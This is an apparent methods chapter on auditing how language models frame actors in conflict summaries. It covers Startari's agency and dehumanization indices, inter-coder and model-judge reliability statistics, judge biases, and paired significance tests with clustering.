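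Separating dehumanization from other kinds of hate speech was harder. Claude reached 78.4% accuracy, while GPT-4.1 mini never did better than chance. Errors also varied by target. Claude missed dehumanization of immigrants and lesbians more often than that of other groups, and Mistral's model wrongly flagged many hateful posts about gay men as dehumanizing. An auditor comparing populations could mistake these errors, like a parser's, for uneven treatment.

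Saffari and colleagues also tried a simple check for denial of agency, which flagged a post if low-agency verbs dominated. Its F1 was 18.0. By the same calculation, it flagged 11% of the dehumanizing posts and 15% of the others, so it was useless for detecting dehumanization. This result doesn't rule out using the check on summaries of a conflict, because many of the posts insulted people by comparing them with animals, which doesn't require low-agency verbs.

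The material differs greatly from a chatbot's prose. Startari gives this example: "Population movements from the affected zone continue to create significant border-management pressures." The sentence contains no insult or animal metaphor, and an official might have good reason to write it. But it refers to people as "movements", reduces whatever drove them out to an "affected zone", and presents their flight as a problem for border officials.

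### Startari's measures

Startari, who is affiliated with universities in Uruguay and Argentina, self-archived a series of five papers on this subject in 2026, on repositories such as Acta Académica and Zenodo. The three relevant here define measures and illustrate them with invented sentences, but report no corpus results. In the last paper of the series, from August, Startari acknowledges that "the empirical work remains to be done".

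The first paper deals with missing perpetrators. Startari (2026), in *Suffering Without Perpetrators*, describes how "sanctions imposed by X restricted access to medicine" can become "access to medicine became limited". This is agent deletion, and restoring the agent would not make the patients political actors. The second paper therefore asks whether each side keeps its own agency. Startari (2026), in *The Grammar of Asymmetric Visibility*, proposes an Agency-Preservation Rate (APR) for each category of actor *a*:

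$$\mathrm{APR}(a) = \frac{\text{conflict-related clauses in which } a \text{ keeps its agency}}{\text{conflict-related clauses that mention } a}$$

A clause preserves agency if it presents the actor as the source of an action, decision, claim or coercive effect. "Iranian officials argued that sanctions violate sovereignty" counts, but "Palestinians were displaced during the operation" does not.

The Asymmetric Visibility Index then compares "dominant-power" actors with "subordinated" ones. Startari describes it in words, without a formula. The simplest version would subtract one rate from the other, so that rates of 0.7 and 0.4 give an index of 0.3, but the index is also supposed to rise when a text blurs responsibility for a dominant power's violence or treats subordinated actors' resistance as a security threat. Startari gives no weights for these factors, so two researchers could get different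 results from the same texts.

The August paper is more precise. Coders check each clause that represents the population for eight properties:

- collective agency: the group acts politically
- grievance or claim: it objects or demands something
- historical memory: relevant history remains
- sovereignty: questions such as self-rule or occupation remain where relevant
- decision capacity: it decides, negotiates or organizes
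- attributable victimhood: the harm it suffers has an identifiable cause
- external-agent visibility: the text still shows an outside actor who produced the event
- collective self-description: the group's own stated position remains

The Political-Subjecthood Retention Rate (PSRR) is the share of these clauses with at least one property "beyond mere mention or passive suffering". The Object Conversion Rate (OCR) is the share in which the population is mainly an object and no property compensates for it. There are eight kinds of object: risk, humanitarian, security, migration, sanctions, instability, extremism and administrative. With *N* clauses,

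$$\mathrm{PSRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} SR_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{OCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} OC_i$$

where *SR* is 1 if the clause retains subjecthood and *OC* is 1 if it converts the population into an object. Both are otherwise 0. The composite, called the Digital Dehumanization Syntax Index (DDSI), is an average of five parts:

$$\mathrm{DDSI} = \frac{\mathrm{OCR} + (1-\mathrm{PSRR}) + \mathrm{CAR} + \mathrm{HCR} + \mathrm{EAD}}{5}$$

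Collective Agency Reduction (CAR) is the loss of the population's collective action. Historical Context Reduction (HCR) is the loss of relevant history. External-Agent Deletion (EAD) is the loss of outside actors in clauses where the source gives an external cause. All three run from 0 to 1, but Startari gives no rule for counting them. The natural rule is to score each as the share of such items in the source that the output drops.

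Startari stresses that a high DDSI describes the structure of a text and is not evidence of hatred or intent, although the word "dehumanization" in its name can suggest otherwise.

### Ten clauses about an island

In a fictional case, a mainland navy blockades an island, and a model summarizes a long report about the blockade. Ten clauses of the summary mention the islanders.

| | Clause | Main code | Result |
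|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The islanders demanded an end to the blockade | Claim | Retained |
| 2 | Their council rejected the mainland's offer | Decision | Retained |
| 3 | The mainland navy shelled the islanders' harbor | External agent | Retained |
| 4 | Mainland shells killed six islanders | Attributable victimhood | Retained |
| 5 | Thousands of islanders need food aid | Humanitarian object | Converted |
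| 6 | Islanders face shortages of medicine | Humanitarian object | Converted |
| 7 | An influx of islanders is straining foreign ports | Migration object | Converted |
| 8 | The islanders remain a source of instability | Instability object | Converted |
| 9 | Aid agencies are registering displaced islanders | Administrative object | Converted |
| 10 | Most islanders live near the coast | None | Neither |

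Four clauses out of ten retain subjecthood, so PSRR is 0.4. Five convert the islanders into objects, so OCR is 0.5. Suppose the source reports four collective acts by the islanders and the summary keeps two, which makes CAR 0.5. If the summary also loses 30% of the relevant history and 40% of the outside actors, then

$$\mathrm{DDSI} = \frac{0.5 + (1-0.4) + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4}{5} = \frac{2.3}{5} = 0.46$$

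Nobody can yet tell whether 0.46 is high, because there are no scores from real texts to compare it with.

#### Counting the same clauses twice

Clauses 5 to 9 raise the index twice, once through OCR and once through 1 − PSRR, because these two of its five parts measure nearly the same thing. If any one of the eight properties is enough to compensate, the definitions allow a clause to count as converted only when it retains no subjecthood, so OCR can never exceed 1 − PSRR.

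In the island case, leaving out OCR and averaging the other four parts barely changes the result, from 0.46 to 0.45. In other cases, it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one text scores 0.8 on both overlapping parts and 0.2 on the other three, and a second text scores 0.3 on both and 0.5 on the other three. The first has the higher DDSI, 0.44 against 0.42, but without OCR the second scores higher, 0.45 against 0.35.

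#### Retaining subjecthood by being shelled

Clauses 3 and 4 count as retaining subjecthood because they identify who did the shelling, although the islanders do nothing in either. Only clauses 1 and 2 report anything the islanders demanded or decided, so counting only those would give a retention rate of 0.2. A list of ten bombings that named the bomber and the dead each time would get a perfect PSRR of 1, even if it never mentioned what the survivors wanted.

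Naming the perpetrator matters, but EAD already covers outside perpetrators. Startari's Victim-Without-Agency Ratio, a secondary measure, works better for the island. It is the share of clauses about suffering that give the victims no political agency, which here is 100%. An auditor could also report two retention rates, one for clauses in which the population acts or makes a claim and one for clauses that only identify who harmed it.

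#### Penalizing a faithful summary

OCR and PSRR measure the output alone, while the other three parts, counted by the natural rule, measure what the output lost from its source. Averaging all five mixes the model's framing with the source's. Suppose a model faithfully summarizes a bulletin about food deliveries, and the summary has an OCR of 0.8, a PSRR of 0.1 and zero for the other three parts. The DDSI would be (0.8 + (1 − 0.1))/5 = 0.34, even though the model kept the source's framing.

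Startari calls for source-controlled tests, but the index does not subtract the source's score. An auditor should calculate PSRR for both texts and report the difference, which would be zero for the bulletin.

### Palestinians, Israelis and Iranians

The Asymmetric Visibility Index requires coders to sort actors into "dominant" and "subordinated" before reading any clauses. Startari lists Israel-linked institutions and makers of American foreign policy as possible dominant actors, and Palestinian and Iranian actors as possible subordinated ones. This sorting is a political judgment that depends on which relationship the coder has in mind. Iran's government is weaker than the US government but has power over Iranians, and Palestinian armed groups are weaker than the Israeli army but have power over their hostages. An Israeli civilian killed in an attack belonged to the stronger side but had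 no power over the attacker.

The August paper handles these cases better. Startari asks coders to distinguish populations, institutions, armed organizations and individuals, and to apply the same rule to Israelis, Iranians and everyone else. Startari also notes that United Nations reporting attributes serious violations both to Israeli forces and to Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups. The table applies one standard to all three populations. The sentences about Palestinians and the one about Iranian medicine come from Startari, and the others are invented to match.

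| | The population acts | The population only has a condition | A specific actor does harm | The whole people becomes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians | Palestinians demanded an end to movement restrictions | Humanitarian conditions deteriorated in Palestinian areas | Palestinian militants carried out an attack | Palestinian violence remains a major regional threat |
| Israelis | Israelis demanded a deal to free the hostages | Trauma deepened in Israeli border towns | Israeli soldiers shot a detainee | Israeli aggression remains a major regional threat |
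| Iranians | Iranians demanded the release of political prisoners | Iran experienced continuing medicine shortages amid economic isolation | Iranian police shot protesters | The Iranian threat remains a major regional concern |

The sentences in the fourth column are critical, and some readers will find them harsh, but they attribute each act to the people who did it. Those in the last column blame everyone of the same nationality. A fair audit would count that as a fault in all three rows.

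The case of Iran also shows that EAD does not register when a summary omits a domestic agent. Startari cites the UN human rights office's concern that sanctions, and companies' excessive caution in complying with them, have affected Iranians' access to medicine. If a source reports this and a summary mentions only "shortages", EAD rises. If a source reports that Iranian police shot protesters and a summary says only that protesters died, EAD stays the same, because the police are not external. EAD would also stay the same if a summary left out Hamas's role in harming Palestinians, or the Israeli police's role in harming Israelis. The measure should cover any agent the source identifies.

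Coders could avoid the initial sorting by calculating a rate for each named actor and reporting pairwise differences. To test whether weaker actors lose more agency, researchers could then add a measure of power, such as control of the territory where the event took place, and check whether it predicts the losses.

### What a first test would need

Researchers first need a coding manual that specifies how to count CAR, HCR and EAD and whether naming a perpetrator is enough to retain subjecthood. They should settle both before they see any output, since either choice can change which population seems worse off. They also need readers who don't know the scores to judge whether each text presents the population as able to act and make demands. In the *New York Times* study, the dominance measure seemed reasonable, but crowd workers' judgments of the paragraphs cast doubt on it.

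The source articles should report claims and decisions by every population in the study, so that the test can detect when a model omits them. Some articles should report harm done by the stronger side and some by the weaker. Others should leave the perpetrator unknown, to check whether a model invents one. Startari recommends swapping the actors in matched articles but warns that this is not enough when the actors differ in legal duties or military capacity. Articles about other wars, such as those in Sudan or Yemen, would show whether models reduce every crisis to needs and dangers, whoever is involved.

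To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between retention rates of 50% and 40%, the study would need about 385 independent clauses for each population. Clauses from the same article tend to resemble each other, so with ten clauses per article and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises to about 730 clauses, or 73 articles, for each population and each model.

Startari lists results that would count against the theory. Dominant actors might lose subjecthood as often as subordinated ones, or the difference might already be in the sources. Models might use security language only because the sources are about security. Humanitarian accounts might keep people's claims and the causes of their suffering, and models might reject a group's claims while still presenting it as a political actor. Startari writes that if controlled tests found no significant difference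 in retention, the claim of asymmetric dehumanization should be rejected or narrowed. But a small study could miss a real difference, and a trivial difference could be statistically significant in a very large one, so researchers would also have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

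## Checking human coders and model judges

Two careful coders can label the same text differently when they use Startari's definitions or most first drafts of a coding manual. An auditor has to show that the labels depend on the text and not on who read it. Much the same checks work for human coders and model judges.

### The manual and the calibration set

A manual should give each label a definition, an example that fits, and an example that looks similar but doesn't fit. For "agent deleted", an example that fits is "three people died of gunshot wounds" in a summary that never mentions the police, although its source says they fired. An example that doesn't fit is "Tear gas was fired" straight after "Police moved into the square", because readers can tell who fired it. Another is "a man was shot last night" when the source doesn't identify the shooter either.

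Borderline cases need written exceptions. For example, Park and colleagues' judge instructions let a first-person narrator drop an attribution such as "police said" unless dropping it presents a contested claim as fact or changes who seems responsible.

Two or more coders then label the same calibration set without seeing each other's labels. The auditor should set the clause boundaries first, because labels can't be compared item by item if coders split the text differently. After the coders discuss their disagreements and revise the manual, they need to label a new set, since they may agree on the old texts only because they discussed them.

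### Correcting agreement for chance

Coders who guessed would still agree fairly often, especially if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with two coders. It compares their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, given how often each coder uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse. Suppose two coders decide whether the agent is deleted in each of 100 clauses:

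| | Coder 2: deleted | Coder 2: not deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: deleted | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder 1: not deleted | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 88 clauses, so *p*ₒ is 0.88. By chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.704 of them, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.704}{1 - 0.704} = 0.59$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats kappa above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. These coders fall just short of 0.6, despite 88% raw agreement. They agreed on only 12 of the 24 clauses that at least one of them marked as deleted.

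Kappa is unstable when a label is rare. If two coders each mark five clauses out of 100 and have two of them in common, they agree on 94 clauses but kappa is 0.37. If one coder also marks a third clause that the other marked, kappa rises to 0.52. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same problem in real data. In four sets of texts where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but the chance-corrected figure was below 0.45.

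This matters for agent deletion, which can be very rare. At the 1.4% rate that Park and colleagues found in summaries, a random calibration set of 100 would contain one or two cases. The auditor can add likely cases to the set, but should then say that kappa describes this enriched set, not ordinary outputs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures, which helps readers tell real inconsistency from an effect of rare labels.

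Agreement between model judges also needs to be corrected for chance. When Anthropic checked the graders for its even-handedness test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar evaluation. But the six models in Anthropic's test passed about 90% of their pairs on average. If two graders each pass pairs at that rate, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a much lower average kappa of 0.118 among three models with identical instructions.

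Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when there are more than two coders, when some labels are missing, or when the labels form a scale. It compares the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

On a severity scale from 0 to 3, alpha can count a disagreement between 2 and 3 as smaller than one between 0 and 3, while plain kappa counts both the same. Alpha doesn't have this advantage for unordered labels such as "police", "protesters" and "nobody". *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) gives the usual thresholds of 0.80 for strong agreement and 0.67 for acceptable agreement.

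An auditor should calculate agreement separately for each label. Coders may agree almost perfectly on whether a clause is passive but poorly on whether a reader can tell who performed the action, and a combined figure would hide the poor agreement.

### How much the judge changes the result

Changing the scoring instructions can reverse a finding on the same texts. Han scored one set of GPT-5.1 answers with an older overall score, with a rubric covering features such as stance, agency and framing, and with a judge that compared the paired answers directly. Higher scores mean larger differences between the answers.

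| Scoring scheme | Surface (group names) | Structural (positions only) | Conditional (names and circumstances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older overall score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Feature rubric | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| Direct comparison | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

Replacing group names with descriptions of positions cuts the difference by over 40% when measured by the older score, but more than doubles it when measured by direct comparison. The same answers could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the names are the problem. On a smaller set of controversial topics, the rubric gave a surface score of 1.25 and direct comparison gave zero.

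Han and a second reader reviewed 20 cases and broadly agreed on eight. In another six, the second reader did not see the same difference or judged its strength differently. In the remaining six, the score did not capture what mattered to a reader, such as both answers shifting towards one position.

Changing the judge model while keeping the same instructions has a smaller effect, but it can still alter a ranking. Phan and colleagues had four models score the same outputs for rhetorical consistency. Each column below corresponds to a different judge.

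| Model scored | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 37.9% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 33.1% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 29.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 26.9% | 34.6% | 26.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 24.1% |

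The ranking of these six models changes with the judge, although Phan and colleagues write that it is the same under every judge. Their own trained model did always come first. GPT-5.5 is third when it judges itself and last when Gemini judges. Grok 4.3 is third with Gemini as judge and last with the other three. The 38.0% they published for GPT-5.5 came from GPT-5.5 judging itself, although Claude's score for it was even more favorable.

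The GPT-5 grader that Anthropic tried accepted some evasive answers. It also sometimes passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude marked those pairs as uneven, and its stricter grading is more useful for an audit of framing.

### Political bias in judges

A judge's rating may depend on who is involved rather than on what the text says. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short political and social statements, each presented to every model without an author and with nine invented or real attributions. Without an author, ratings were mostly above 90%. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered ratings from all four models, and those from DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, fell by 24 points on international relations.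 DeepSeek Reasoner rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

An obvious safeguard is to replace the names with neutral labels such as "Group A" before judging. Abboud and colleagues did this with a subset of their country pairs and found little change. Claude's scores for the real conflicts fell by only 0.20 points out of 15 more than its scores for fictional countries. The names may have mattered less because the judge compared two answers for inconsistency and did not have to agree with either.

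Some models also understate strong positions, so they would miss framing bias as judges. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small open models on tweets about abortion. Humans had labeled 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion. With a neutral prompt, the models labeled only 27.9% to 43.9% that way, mostly because they labeled too many as taking no stance.

Using several judges does not help if they lean the same way. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen from across the political range of the models it had tested, and they agreed closely, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. The judges then scored control texts on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning. The left-wing text averaged 50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text 15.5. All three judges gave the balanced text similar scores, so averaging them did not bring it to zero. The balanced text may itself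 have leaned left, since there was only one, but an auditor should still run controls like these before trusting a panel.

### Style, order and family

Model judges also respond to features unrelated to framing. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, the judges scored between 0.10 and 0.76. Two people who checked 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. If a model answers questions about the police in bullet points and questions about protesters in prose, the judge may mistake the formatting for a difference in treatment. Stripping the formatting before the judge compares the answers removes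 this problem.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that model reviewers of research papers preferred versions rewritten in more confident language, often by enough to reverse the decision to accept or reject. An audit can't remove this effect by deleting hedges, because unequal hedging is part of framing, but it can ask the judge to label hedges separately from the quality of the argument.

Some judges change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues report in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) that 55.4% of verdicts changed when four families of open models compared pairs of answers in both orders. Soumik found almost no preference for the first answer, but tested newer models on identical answers, where a judge can easily declare a tie. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from consistently favoring one side. Judging each pair in both orders requires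 twice as many judgments but also shows how large the bias is. Counting every reversed verdict as a tie discards any real difference in those pairs.

Barring a model from judging its own outputs is sensible, but related models can favor each other too. To measure this, Awuni and colleagues compared the support that family *f*'s answers received from their own family's judge with the average from the other three families:

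$$\text{lift}(f) = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Here *P*(*j*, *f*) is the average support that judge *j* gives to answers from family *f*. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from Qwen's judge and 0.544 from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. The lifts ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge scored its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because Qwen's answers were better. That comparison gave a difference of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for the weaker Yi family, although both had a lift of 7.6.

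The evidence on self-preference is mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections higher on average, but no significant self-preference remained after controlling for quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair test must compare a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from an equally capable model. Still, using a judge from an unrelated model family takes little effort and removes the need to settle the question.

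### Quoted evidence and human panels

A judge's label can be checked if the judge has to quote the text that supports it. In *MABPD* (2026), Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues gave no weight to a claim of bias without a supporting quotation, and used a program to check that the quoted words were in the article. The program accepted partial matches, so a garbled quotation could still pass.

To show that an output omits an actor, the judge should quote both the source passage that names the actor and the output passage that reports the act without one, as Park and colleagues required of their judges. A person can then check the label in seconds. Quotations are less useful for finding what a judge missed, so the auditor should also read a sample of outputs in which the judge found nothing.

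Comparing a model judge with a human panel shows how often the judge is wrong. Abboud and colleagues had two people score 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores, and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

| Comparison | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen half |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and humans | 0.50 | 0.69 |
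| GLM-4.7 and humans | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the other half to maximize disagreement, so the right-hand column better represents ordinary pairs. GLM's bias scores were 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude's, depending on the model, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically and led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Scores from different judges therefore aren't interchangeable, even when the judges rank models similarly.

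Other panels of model judges have agreed less closely with human raters. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average ratings of three model judges and those of three human raters on the political slant of 100 answers. The answers came from the condition in which the judges agreed least, so this was a hard test.

A model judge can agree with human coders overall and still bias an audit that compares groups. Suppose a model deletes the agent in 20% of acts by police and 20% of acts by protesters, and the judge catches 70% of the deletions for police but 90% for protesters. Even without false alarms, the measured rates would be 14% for police and 18% for protesters. The human panel should check enough cases for each actor to estimate the judge's errors separately.

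### Merging labels or keeping the disagreement

In the ReTold-2k dataset, pairs of judges disagreed on 65.9% of accountability judgments that implicated the perpetrator, but on only 2.7% of the others. Park and colleagues conclude that judges disagree when responsibility is at stake. Part of the contrast comes from how they sorted the cases. Judges recorded whom a distortion affected only after detecting one, so at least one judge had found a distortion in every perpetrator case. The other group includes all the cases where neither judge found a distortion, which count as agreement. Comparing distortions that affect perpetrators with those that affect victims would be a fairer test.

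Three of the researchers then relabeled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed, marking each as a warranted distortion, an unwarranted distortion or no distortion. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two coders. Kappa was 0.38 on the 32 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, and −0.07 on the 18 where the judges had disagreed about whether it was warranted. Because the sample included only disputed cases, these figures measure agreement on hard cases, not the reliability of the labels in general.

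On the 18 cases about warrant, one researcher called 15 distortions warranted and none unwarranted, while another called two warranted and 12 unwarranted. The researchers also disagreed about whether every case contained a distortion. Both models had detected one in all 18, but 15 of the researchers' 54 labels were "no distortion".

Auditors usually merge conflicting labels by majority vote, because they need a single rate for each actor to compare actors, and because voting removes some careless mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But judges trained on similar data often make the same errors. The result also depends on which judges are chosen. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the makeup of a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families.

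Park and colleagues argue against merging labels because it hides disagreement. In eight of the 50 cases, the three researchers each gave a different label, so there was no majority. They released every judge's labels separately and recommend that anyone testing a new detector report its agreement with each judge. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of French headlines about two political parties, merges its model labels by majority vote but separately reports agreement between the models and accuracy against a human audit.

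How to handle disagreement between coders should depend on the label. Coders can discuss and settle whether a source names the shooter, because that is a factual question. A majority vote can't settle whether a narrator's viewpoint excuses leaving the shooter out, which is a value judgment. For such labels, the auditor should calculate the gap between actors separately for each judge. If three judges' gaps are 12, 9 and −6 percentage points, the average of 5 hides their disagreement about which side the model favors.

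## Deciding whether a difference is bias

Even with reliable labels, an auditor still has to decide whether a difference in how a model describes two actors is bias. If the model omits the agent more often for one army than for another, it may be treating the armies unfairly, or they may have done different things. The answer depends on which of three standards the auditor applies. Equal treatment requires the model to describe comparable acts by comparable actors in comparable ways. Fidelity requires it to keep the source's account of who did what. Fit with the known facts requires it to agree with all the reliable evidence about an event, including any the source leaves out.

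### When the standards conflict

Suppose a shell hits a clinic in a fictional war and kills five people. An article reports that the mayor blamed Army A, which denied firing. The auditor makes a second version that names Army B instead. Investigators have attributed 40 earlier attacks on clinics to Army A and two to Army B. The table gives a verdict on three ways a model could summarize the two versions.

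| What the model writes | Equal treatment | Fidelity | Known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both: the mayor blamed the army, which denied firing | Met | Met | Accurate, but omits the armies' records |
| In both: the same, plus the army's record of attacking clinics | Same rule, but harsher text for Army A | Not met, since the article omits the records | Met |
| "Army A shelled a clinic", but "the mayor blamed Army B" | Not met | Not met for Army A | Not met, since nobody has established who fired |

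The first two are defensible, but most paired tests would show a gap in the second, even though the model applied one rule to both armies. The third fails every standard because Army A's record makes it a more likely suspect but doesn't show who fired this shell.

The task usually determines which standard matters most. A user who asks for a summary wants the article's content, so fidelity comes first. A user who asks what investigators know about attacks on clinics needs the facts, and an answer that described the two armies identically would be wrong. Invented events have no facts beyond the prompt, so the standard left is equal treatment. Auditors should choose the standard before they see any output. Otherwise they can excuse almost any gap by switching to a standard the model meets.

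Another way to avoid the conflict is to write texts that contain enough evidence to determine the right answer. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) does this with about 1,000 sentence templates per task. In one, a country announces an ambitious policy, but its funding claims collapse when partners ask for verification. The right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so a model that changes its label with the name is relying on the name over the evidence. Across 16 open-weight models, Western countries scored well above countries of the Global South. Israel scored above average on three tasks (0.149) but far below average on detecting breaches of international law (−0.427). The researchers acknowledge that such differences may reflect something like world knowledge as well as unfairness, but in these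 templates the right label doesn't depend on knowledge about the country.

A model's knowledge of the world can also skew tests that use invented events. A model that knows how two countries relate may find one version of a scenario plausible and reject the other as false. Abboud and colleagues call this the accuracy channel. When they told models to assume that all stated facts were accurate, Qwen3.5-122B's inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points out of 15. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year the training data covered, raised Qwen3.5-397B's score by 1.19 points. Across models and both changes, the scores correlated strongly with how often a model rejected only one version (r = 0.90). Users still get unequal answers, but the remedy is to teach the model to reason about hypotheticals rather than to correct a preference for one country.

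### Innocent explanations and their controls

Four innocent explanations account for many gaps, and each has its own control.

| Explanation | Control | What would still suggest bias |
|---|---|---|
| The actors did different things | Invent the events, or match real ones by type of act, number of dead and strength of evidence | The gap remains among matched events |
| The source had already left out the actor | Count only acts whose agent the source names | The model drops named agents more often for one actor |
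| Short summaries lose detail about everyone | Fix the length of both source and summary, and test several lengths | One actor loses more at the same length |
| Nobody knows who did it | Remove these acts from the deletion rate and test them separately | The model guesses more readily about one actor |

Compression can produce a difference that looks like bias, or reveal actual bias. If articles about Army A are longer, a model has to cut more from them, so it will omit Army A as the agent more often even if it treats both armies alike. But suppose the articles are equally long, and the model omits 10% of agents for each army in 200-word summaries, but 40% for Army A and 20% for Army B in 50-word summaries. Lack of space explains why both rates rose, but not why Army A's rose more.

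Acts by unknown actors serve as negative controls because naming an agent for them would be an error. An auditor can write articles that place one army near an explosion without establishing who caused it, and include deaths with no perpetrator, such as a heart attack during a march. Without these cases, a model that always blamed the nearest army would get a perfect score for agent deletion. The constructed results below illustrate the use of these controls.

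| | Army A | Army B |
|---|---|---|
| Source names the army, model omits it | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Source does not say who did it, model blames the army | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The deletion rates are equal, but the model falsely blames Army A six times as often. Negative controls also test the coders, because a coder or model judge that marks the heart attack example as "agent deleted" is applying the label wrongly.

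### A significance test, and why 300 pairs may be only 30

Suppose a model summarizes 300 pairs of articles that differ only in which army acted. In 42 pairs it deletes the agent only for Army A, and in 21 only for Army B. In the other 237 it deletes both agents or neither. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores those 237 pairs because they don't favor either army. With *b* and *c* as the two one-sided counts, the statistic is

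$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(42-21)^2}{42+21} = \frac{441}{63} = 7.0$$

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.008. If the model were equally likely to delete either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 8 of every 1,000 such audits. Some textbooks add a "continuity correction" or use an exact version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions in 9,595 scenarios and recommends against both, because these versions miss too many real differences. The "mid-*p*" version is a good choice for small samples.

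All these versions assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose instead that the 300 pairs come from 30 events, each with ten differently worded pairs of articles. The same totals could then arise like this:

| Number of events | Deleted only for A, per event | Deleted only for B, per event | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

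Valerie Durkalski and colleagues adapted McNemar's test for such clusters. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used their version to compare patients' answers with those of relatives, because each patient had answered many questions. When every event has the same number of pairs, the formula simplifies to

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2} = \frac{21^2}{3(8^2) + 2(6^2) + 9(1^2)} = \frac{441}{273} \approx 1.6$$

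The *p*-value is now about 0.20. The denominator would have been around 63, as in the simple test, if the 63 one-sided deletions had been independent. It is 273 because the deletions cluster in a few events, so the data provide about as much evidence as 15 independent one-sided deletions would.

Even this adjusted figure is rough, because five events dominate the result. A permutation test avoids the approximation by randomly reversing the sign of each event's difference many times and counting how often the total reaches 21 in either direction. Here it gives a *p*-value of 0.27. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes this kind of test, but the auditor has to enter one difference per event, not one per pair. An R package on CRAN covers the clustered versions of McNemar's test.

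The model deleted the agent only for Army A in 14% of pairs and only for Army B in 7%, a difference of 7 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 12 points, while calculating it from the 30 events gives −4 to 18. The wider interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 18 points, so it does not show that the model is fair. If other events varied as much as these, the auditor would need about 140 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

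Asking the model for more answers about the same events helps much less. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), four answers per question halve the variance of the average score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions the test happens to include. Miller also found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after accounting for clusters of questions about the same passage, and recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

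### Many comparisons, small effects and extreme cases

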